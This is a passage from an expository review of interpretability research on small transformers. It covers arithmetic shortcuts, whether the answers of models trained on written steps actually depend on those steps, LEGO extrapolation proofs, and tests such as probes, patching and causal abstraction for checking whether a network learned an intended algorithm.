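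The written steps multiply all of 4732 by one digit at a time, whereas the network seems to collect single-digit products internally, column by column. It also can't pass the carry along as a person would, because it forms the running sum in its second layer, which is its last, and attention at the next position can't reach it there. It therefore has to reconstruct the carry for every digit from the original digit pairs and the digits already written. The network has learned a computational shortcut that gives the right answers, at least for numbers of the training length.

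Bai and colleagues also found that, in the network's final layer, the vectors for the even digits form a pentagon and those for the odd digits form another, parallel to it. Six simple wave patterns reproduce nearly all the variation in these vectors. The stalled network showed no obvious structure of this kind. The researchers did not replace the stored products with those from another problem, which would have tested more directly whether the network uses them as the attention maps suggest.

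### A loss on the running sum

If the stalled network lacks the running sum, training it to compute that sum should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and added a penalty for errors in the sum:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (readout − running sum)²

The average covers both heads and all eight digits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this change alone, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It learned the digits from the outside in, finishing with the sixth from the right. Its attention maps resembled those of the network trained with written steps, although one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

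The comparison is good evidence that two layers are enough and that the difficulty is in finding the solution. The remedy still requires knowing the right intermediate value and supplying it for every digit, much like giving feedback on every variable in LEGO. Bai and colleagues suggest that a more general method might also work, but don't have one. They tested only four-digit numbers, so neither form of training is known to work on longer ones.

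### Multiplication on a grid

Wei argues that multiplication requires connections between distant digits only because the numbers are written in a row. Wei placed the product of every pair of binary digits on a grid. Each step moves values one cell diagonally towards the first column and passes carries between neighbouring cells in that column, so no cell needs information from further away.

A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of two to six bits. When Wei applied the network repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in the tests. Here the network does follow the intended chain, which has about as many steps as each number has bits.

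The grid makes the task much easier, because it already contains all the digit products in a useful arrangement. The network also trained on the correct next state of the grid at every step, so it had even more help with intermediate results than Bai and colleagues' network.

Wei trained transformers on the same grid in the same way. They learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes this to softmax attention, whose weights change with the size of the grid. Bringing the relevant digits closer together was therefore not enough to make transformers extrapolate. Bai and colleagues' explanation remains plausible for the case they studied, a transformer that reads the digits in a row.

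### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model that writes out its steps may still reach the answer without relying on them. Dziri and colleagues found a sign of this in multiplications of a size left out of training. Of the solutions with correct final answers, 82.3% contained at least one mistake in the steps.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, created a small task to find out when this happens. (They are not the group that studied grokking on combined facts.) Each example has a problem, one written step and an answer, with all arithmetic modulo 97:

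2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

Three-layer transformers were trained from scratch on 2 million examples, some with deliberate errors. In some examples, a random number replaced one of the two numbers being multiplied. In others, a random number replaced the result of the multiplication in the written step. The final answer was always that of the original problem, so the mix of errors determined whether the problem or the written step predicted the answer more reliably.

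Wang and colleagues define two extreme ways a model can reach its answer. In stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the written step, and in skip-step reasoning, it depends only on the problem. They call a model faithful if it always writes the right step and then reasons stepwise. This is stricter than requiring correct steps and a correct answer, because a model could write correct steps but work out the answer directly from the problem.

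The causal test replaces the number in the written step. For example, it might change the step after "2 × 9 − 19" from "18 − 19" to "50 − 19". A stepwise network should then answer 31, while a skip-step network should still answer 96. The test measures how often the network's most likely answer stays the same.

With few errors in the written steps, the answer almost always changed, so the networks were using the steps. Above a certain error rate, they began to ignore them. There is no single threshold, because it depends on how many errors the problems contain. Three combinations show the pattern:

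| Errors in problems | Errors in written steps | Method at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Uses the written step |
| 10% | 10% | Mixed |
| 1% | 10% | Ignores the written step |

Networks also used the written step when the data contained no errors, even though calculating from the original problem would have predicted every training answer just as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn the simpler calculation. Getting the answer takes one operation from the written step but two from the original problem. Consistent with this explanation, when the original problem was harder, the steps could contain more errors before networks started to skip them. When the simpler expression came first and the full problem second, the answer still depended on the simpler expression.

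The network in the last row of the table first learned the format, then used the written step, which gave about 90% accuracy. It eventually ignored the step and reached about 99%, so skipping was the better way to predict these data. Longer training made skipping more likely, but the timing and even the final method varied between random seeds.

Between these stages, the network became very uncertain whenever the problem and the step implied different answers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a form of self-verification. The uncertainty does show that the network detected the disagreement, but the network used that information poorly. When errors are equally common in the problem and the step, the best prediction divides nearly all the probability between the two implied answers, whereas the network spread it over all 97 numbers.

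A further experiment is less convincing. Wang and colleagues changed the task to (a ± b) × c modulo 38 and looked at problems where c was 0, 2 or 19, where they think a shortcut is possible. Replacing the written number had less effect on these problems. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, and if c is 19, it can only be 0 or 19. A network that used the written step would therefore often give the same answer after the replacement, so the test can't distinguish stepwise calculation from a shortcut on these problems.

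### Right answers before right steps

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on invented facts and on questions that combined them. These networks often answered correctly while leaving out steps or writing ones that contradicted the answer, but they did so early in training instead of late. With more training, the steps and answers came to agree.

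The two results are compatible. Skipping appeared late in Wang and colleagues' experiment because errors in the steps made it more accurate than following them, whereas Pengmei and colleagues generated correct steps from a known set of facts. Pengmei and colleagues also mainly compared how often the steps and answers were right, which doesn't establish that the answers depended on the steps.

Written steps helped most where a network had to look up one fact after another. On facts that never appeared in combined training questions, where ordinary transformers fail when reasoning internally, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. Accuracy at putting three entities in order rose from 18% to 92%.

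But correct steps did not guarantee a correct answer. In one task, the network had to find the only entity that met two conditions. On new entities, it wrote the right intermediate results 93% of the time but gave the right answer only 1% of the time. The last step, finding the entity common to two lists, was evidently too hard for it.

### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, examined the last step in small language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu had them solve 500 of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, edited their written solutions, and asked them to complete only the final answer. The table shows the accuracy of two models on problems that they had originally solved:

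| Written solution before the answer | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong numbers everywhere except the final result | 100% | 99% |
| Wrong numbers everywhere | 7% | 8% |
| Right steps, wrong final result | 8% | 8% |
| Right steps, cut off before the final result | 40% | 18% |
| No steps | 11% | 2% |

When the written solution ended in a wrong result, both models copied that result more than 90% of the time. They could sometimes work out the correct result from the same steps when the solution stopped before it, so having a number to copy kept them from using an ability they had. In about three-quarters of the cases where they succeeded, though, they may have had only a single operation left to do.

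The copying depends on wording as well as position. When Liu added a wrong number after the right result in the form "the answer is X", the two models copied it nearly 90% of the time. In the form "Note: X", they copied it 21% and 34% of the time. The third model, Gemma 2 2B, copied only 12–19% of the numbers added in this way, but editing the solutions disrupted its answers in general, so its results are harder to interpret. Larger models also copied wrong numbers less often, with Qwen2.5 7B copying 10% of them and Llama 3.1 8B between 5% and 32%.

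Copying the last number is a sensible way to finish a solution that already contains the answer. It becomes a statistical shortcut only when the last number is wrong or isn't the answer. Wang and colleagues say a model is reasoning stepwise when it follows an altered step instead of returning to the problem, and they count this as faithful. Liu treats much the same behaviour as unfaithful because the answer doesn't depend on the earlier steps.

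The difference arises because Wang and colleagues' step still leaves a subtraction, so following it requires some calculation, whereas Liu's models have nothing left to calculate. Liu's tests therefore can't show whether the models used their earlier steps to produce the final result. Testing that would require changing an early number and letting the model write the rest of the solution itself.

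If researchers test a model by altering the early steps but leaving the final result in place, the answer will probably stay the same even if the model needed those steps to reach it.

### A proof for written steps on LEGO

In LEGO, a model needs each written value to work out the next one, so it can't finish by copying. Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the task with written steps, and they used the proof to explain when it will extrapolate to longer chains.

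The network's input is all the clauses, such as b = −a, followed by the values written so far. To write the next value, its attention has to find the latest value and the clause that uses its variable. The feed-forward network then applies the operation in that clause. For example, if the latest value is a = +1, attention has to find b = −a, and the feed-forward network has to produce b = −1.

The proof relies on several simplifications:

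- The network has no position encoding, and each clause enters as a single unit with separate slots for its variables, operation and value.
- Training has two stages. The feed-forward network first learns single steps while attention is uniform. It then stays fixed while attention learns from chains of two steps.
- Only the parts of the attention weights that compare variable names can change.
- The guarantee holds as the vocabulary grows without limit, and it assumes that the earlier written values are correct.

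A one-layer network with no information about position gives the same answer whatever the order of the clauses, so it can't use positional shortcuts. It has to search by variable name, whereas the written steps that worked for parity relied on a bias towards recent tokens.

### How the group limits extrapolation

Each step is the same in a longer chain, but more irrelevant clauses can draw attention away from the relevant ones, as the ignored bits do in sparse flip-flop strings. How far the network extrapolates therefore depends on how sharply training has focused its attention.

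This in turn depends on the operations. In one type of task, exactly one operation turns any given value into any other. Examples include keeping or flipping a sign and turning a six-position dial by a chosen amount. If the network reads the wrong operation, it gets the wrong answer, so training pushes it to focus very sharply. Huang and colleagues proved that after training on chains of one and two steps, such a network can solve chains whose length grows as d^c, where d is the vocabulary size and c is some constant between 0 and 1.

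In the other type, the operations are all the permutations of a set, and the network tracks where one object goes. With five positions, 24 of the 120 permutations move an object from position 2 to position 4, so about one clause in five gives the right answer by accident. Attending to such a clause does no harm in training, so training discourages it less. The network's attention becomes focused enough for the training length and somewhat beyond, and the proof guarantees extrapolation only by a constant factor.

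This is a different kind of weakness from the sign count. The network learns the right procedure, but a slightly inaccurate version of it is enough to solve the training problems, and the inaccuracy causes errors only on longer inputs.

### Training on its own solutions

For permutations, Huang and colleagues extended the range by self-training. A network that has learned chains of one length writes solutions for chains twice as long, then trains on them. These solutions are nearly always right, because the network can already extrapolate that far. The longer chains contain more irrelevant clauses, so training on them concentrates the network's attention on the relevant ones, even though they add no new facts about the operations. The network can then solve chains twice as long again. Repeating this eventually reaches the longest possible chain, which uses every variable once.

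For five or more objects, the result also covers problems that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve when it answers directly, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different complexity classes. Earlier theoretical work had shown that transformers can in principle solve such problems with written steps. Huang and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find a solution, at least in their simplified setting.

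The experiments trained a one-layer network with two heads on chains of five steps. On the six-position dial, the network was almost perfect on chains of up to 160 steps. On permutations of five objects, it worked only on chains modestly longer than those in training. After three rounds of self-training, on chains of 10, 20 and 40 steps, it did as well on permutations as on the dial. In these tests the network had to rely on values it had produced at earlier steps, a harder condition than the one in the proof.

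The attention maps are consistent with the explanation. When the chains grew from 10 to 20 steps, attention to the relevant clause fell in both tasks. In the permutation task, it became especially weak for clauses late in the input.

These results weaken Dziri and colleagues' claim that writing one token at a time is itself a fundamental obstacle to long calculations. GPT-3 could instead have failed on larger multiplications because of how it learned to find information in its written steps. The LEGO result doesn't prove this, because each LEGO step needs only one clause and one value, while a middle digit in long multiplication needs several products and a carry.

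## Testing whether a model learned the algorithm

The proof for LEGO describes what a simplified network must learn. Researchers have to work out from experiments what method an ordinary trained network uses, and they can mean several things when they say it has learned the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm adds 3, 5, 2 and 4 from left to right, with running totals of 3, 8, 10 and 14. The weakest claim is that the network gives the right sum for every list. It could do that by computing 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 4 = 6, then 8 + 6 = 14, without forming the running total 10.

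A stronger claim is that the network computes the same intermediate values as adding one number at a time. For the input 3, 5, 2 and 4, it can do this in two rounds. First, every position adds the number just before it, which gives 3, 8, 7 and 6. Then every position adds the result from two places back, which gives 3, 8, 10 and 14. These are the correct running totals, but the network gets 14 from 6 + 8, while adding one number at a time gets it from 10 + 4. The strongest claim, that the network performs the same steps in the same order, is therefore false for this network. Networks that merge neighbouring permutations work in much the same way.

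Most tasks have too many valid inputs to try them all, so testing a model's answers can only rule out particular alternatives, not prove even the weakest claim.

### Inputs on which procedures disagree

The simplest way to rule out an alternative rule is to test the model on problems where that rule and the algorithm give different answers, as the separate chains and cliques did for the degree rule in graphs. Correct answers on such problems count against that rule but not against rules nobody has thought of, which are easy to miss even in a small task.

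*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) describes two-layer transformers trained on sequences in which some tokens were the sum, modulo 64, of the K tokens before them. With K = 3, a sequence might contain 5, 1, 4, 10, 15, where the last two are sums. The network should get 15 by adding 1, 4 and 10. But when one sum follows another, it can also double the previous sum and subtract the first token that went into it, which gives 2 × 10 − 5 = 15. This shortcut needs only two tokens, however large K is.

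To find out which method the networks used, Dong scored them separately on sums that didn't follow another sum. After 5, 1, 4, 20, for example, the right answer is 25 but the shortcut gives 35. With K = 2, accuracy on these positions was 94% of the accuracy where both methods work. That ratio fell to 11% with K = 3 and 3% with K = 4. The networks had switched to the shortcut, so Dong withdrew the measurements for K = 3 and above as evidence about the intended task.

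In July 2026, Dong advised looking for such identities in advance, testing positions where the shortcut and the intended solution disagree, and reporting separate scores for the two instead of only a combined one. The shortcut's score matters because a network that gets these positions wrong may have learned neither method.

### Longer problems and withheld rules

A network that solves longer problems than it trained on can't be using stored answers for each length. But it may still be using a statistical shortcut, as did the looped networks that solved chains of 80 facts from the last few relations.

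Failures on longer problems are even harder to interpret. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) attributes them to position encodings and the structure of sequences, not to a limit on what transformers can compute, but does not test this explanation. Positions not seen in training do explain part of the failure on longer parity problems.

In Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, the networks in the length tests had no position vectors, so position vectors can't explain their failures. The networks had to choose the bracket that closes the most recent open one, on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. Wen and colleagues proved that, in their two-layer setting, a network can be right at every length only if the effects of each matched pair of brackets on later predictions cancel out. In the trained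 networks these effects didn't fully cancel, and what remains can add up over a long string. Accuracy improved when the researchers penalised networks for changing their predictions when extra matched brackets were added at the start of a string.

Another test withholds a rule from training instead of a length. Gray used a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and the network never received feedback during training on the result for one of them. Changing any single cell reverses the result, so the patterns most similar to the withheld one all have the opposite result. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour and similar methods must therefore fail on it.

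Two-layer transformers recovered the missing result in 8 of 80 initial runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns that had failed at first. Recovering the result is good evidence that the network isn't simply matching similar examples, but it doesn't show what steps the network takes.

The training data contained indirect evidence of the missing result. The network predicted several time steps in a row, and a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors one step later, where training did correct them. Gray calculated that two time steps are enough to determine the missing result, but one step gives no information about it. Failure on a withheld rule is therefore evidence against a network having learned the algorithm only if the training data determine the answer.

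### State-equivalence tests

If two inputs leave an automaton in the same state, any continuation must give the same result after either one. For parity, 1100 and 0000 both lead to the even state, but a network that counts ones may handle them differently.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops two tests from this idea that need only the model's outputs. The compression test takes two beginnings that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two beginnings that lead to different states and checks whether the model recognises the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them. In the main experiments, a model accepted a continuation if it gave every token a probability above 1%.

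Checking only the next token can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A model that picks a column at random, without using the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths computed with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks.

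| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe reads location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The compression score gives a pair of beginnings zero if the model accepts even one continuation after the first but not after the second. This can happen because a probability is slightly above or below the threshold, so we can't tell from a score of 10% how much the model's continuations differed.

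The detour tests are better evidence that the differences mattered. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's turns with the legal turn it considered least likely. When they replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

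A transformer trained on synthetic Othello games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Next-token accuracy and probes had shown little difference between the two. Even a perfect score would show only that a model treats states correctly, not how it computes them.

### Probes and attention maps

A successful probe shows only that a value is present, so the LEGO probes couldn't settle how the networks reached their answers. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives an example of a value that a probe can read but that the network apparently doesn't use where the probe finds it. The transformers in the paper had to give one digit of a number N in another base B. In base 16, for instance, 500 is 1 × 256 + 15 × 16 + 4, so the digit in the sixteens place is 15. A natural way to find that digit is to divide 500 by 16, round down to 31, and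 take the remainder when 31 is divided by 16.

The networks were 99.83% accurate on new combinations of number and base. A linear probe could recover the rounded quotient (31 in the example) at the token that specifies which digit to give, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions received from this token with what they would have received from it in another problem. The answer never changed when the other problem had a different number or base, although it should have if the answer positions had been receiving the quotient. When the other problem asked for a different digit, the network gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time.

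The answer positions therefore read only which digit to give. The network might still compute the quotient there, but Darade and Thorat did not fully analyse this possibility. Probes could also read the intermediate values fairly well before the network was trained, so probe results need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

A network can also use information that a probe fails to detect. In image networks trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer vectors that affected the answer even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them.

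Attention maps have similar problems. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on brackets from 40 random starting points. The networks' attention patterns differed almost as much as random patterns would, by an average of 2.20 compared with 2.85. They also proved that a network can solve the task with uniform attention, so an uninformative map doesn't mean the network has failed to learn the rule.

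A clear attention map can correctly show how a model solves a task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied networks in which each closing bracket attended almost entirely to the matching opening one. Blocking that link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one. This experiment provides convincing evidence that the networks used these links to match distant brackets.

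### Changing activations

Interventions can also be misleading when they have no effect. Sharma and colleagues could recover each bracket's nesting depth using probes, but removing that information from the main activations hardly changed the model's answers. Intervening on the queries and keys instead showed that the depth information did help to direct attention. An activation may also seem unimportant because the network has another copy of the same information.

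When patching an activation changes the answer, that activation matters for the problems tested. The network may behave differently on other problems, and averaging over all problems can hide the difference, as it would have for the parity-associative permutation models. When Wu and colleagues traced individual attention heads in their variable-binding network, they used only programs on which its early-line rule failed.

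They also replaced only part of an activation. They used probes to find 10 directions that carried a number and 26 that carried a variable's name, then swapped each set separately between programs. The swaps had the predicted effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names. Replacing part of the vector is more informative than replacing all of it, which could change many things at once.

### Matching a whole algorithm

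*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) extends patching from single values to complete algorithms. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables that depend on one another, then chooses an alignment that matches each variable to some of the network's activations. For any two inputs, the researcher copies a variable's value from one run to the other, in both the algorithm and the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two always respond the same way.

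*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures partial success by the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. That share needs a baseline. On a signed-assignment chain with random inputs, for example, c has the same value in about half the pairs, and swapping it in those pairs should not change the output. An accurate network that never used c would therefore still match the algorithm about half the time.

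A failed match rules out only the chosen alignment. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that always gives the right answer but fails to match the algorithm under one alignment. Researchers can have a program search for a better alignment, but the search may have too much freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that unrestricted non-linear alignments can match any network to any algorithm.

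Simple alignments can produce false matches too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. No other part of the model uses this neuron. Another direction in the activations controls whether the model writes "is" or "are". If the alignment uses a direction halfway between the two, swapping activations along it turns a difference in gender into a change of verb. The verb then seems to depend on gender, although it normally doesn't.

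Sutter and colleagues found such false features using only linear alignments, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A sensible control is to run the same search for an algorithm that can't explain the network's ordinary answers. If that algorithm also matches well, a high score is weak evidence that the network learned the algorithm being tested.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether a hypothesis leaves anything out. Suppose the hypothesis is that one activation carries only the value of c. The researcher replaces this activation with one from a random problem in which c has the same value, and makes similar replacements throughout the network. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should hardly change. A large drop means that the activations carried other information the model uses. A vague hypothesis passes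 too easily. For example, the hypothesis that every activation depends on the whole input allows no replacements, so accuracy can't change.

### A protocol for a signed-assignment chain

Suppose a network solves nearly all new chains such as a = +1; b = −a; c = b; d = −c, where d = +1. It could be using any of these procedures:

- following the chain from a to d
- merging clauses in pairs, so that d = −c and c = b become d = −b
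- counting minus signs

Following and merging always give the right answer, so only counting makes errors that a test of answers can detect. The next step is to change the chain and write down each procedure's prediction for d:

| Change to the chain | Following or merging | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Repeat b = −a | +1 | −1 |
| Add e = −a | +1 | −1 |
| Repeat c = b | +1 | +1 |
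| Add e = a | +1 | +1 |

The last two rows are controls. If the network also fails on them, the unfamiliar format is causing at least some of the errors, so failures on the other changed chains are only weak evidence that it is counting.

Dong advises reporting separately how often the network gives the intended answer and how often it gives the shortcut's answer. With only two possible values, every wrong answer matches the shortcut's, even if the network is guessing. A dial with six positions works better. Each clause turns the dial by some amount, and the shortcut adds up every turn in the input. A random wrong answer then matches the shortcut's only one time in five.

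Distinguishing following from merging requires an intervention. A suitable second problem is a = −1; b = −a; c = b; d = c. Here b and c are both +1, whereas in the original chain they are both −1. The two problems have the same final answer, the same number of minus signs and identical clauses for b and c. If the researcher copies one activation from the second problem into the original chain, the procedures predict these values for d:

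| Activation copied | Following | Merging | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one for b | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The one for c | −1 | +1 | +1 |

An answer of −1 is informative because d is +1 in both problems, so the network can't just be repeating the second problem's answer. The researcher has to try every layer, because an activation matters only after the network computes the value and before it uses it. If copying c never changes the answer but copying b does, the most likely explanation is merging, though a second copy of c elsewhere in the network would give the same result. Repeating the test on many chains shows whether the network uses different procedures for different problems.

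### Which question each test answers

| Test | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs where procedures disagree | Does the network use this particular shortcut? | An unfamiliar format can cause the errors |
| Length extrapolation | Does the method work on longer problems? | New positions can cause a failure |
| Withheld rules | Can the network work out a rule without direct examples? | The training data may not determine the rule |
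| State equivalence | Does the model treat inputs that lead to the same state alike? | The score depends on a probability threshold |
| Probe | Can a simple classifier read this value? | The network may not use the value |
| Attention map | Where does each position take information from? | Equally accurate networks can have very different maps |
| Patching | Does this activation affect the answer? | A second copy can hide the effect |
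| Causal abstraction | Do internal changes have the effects that the algorithm predicts? | The alignment can join unrelated directions |
| Causal scrubbing | Does the hypothesis cover everything that matters? | A vague hypothesis passes easily |
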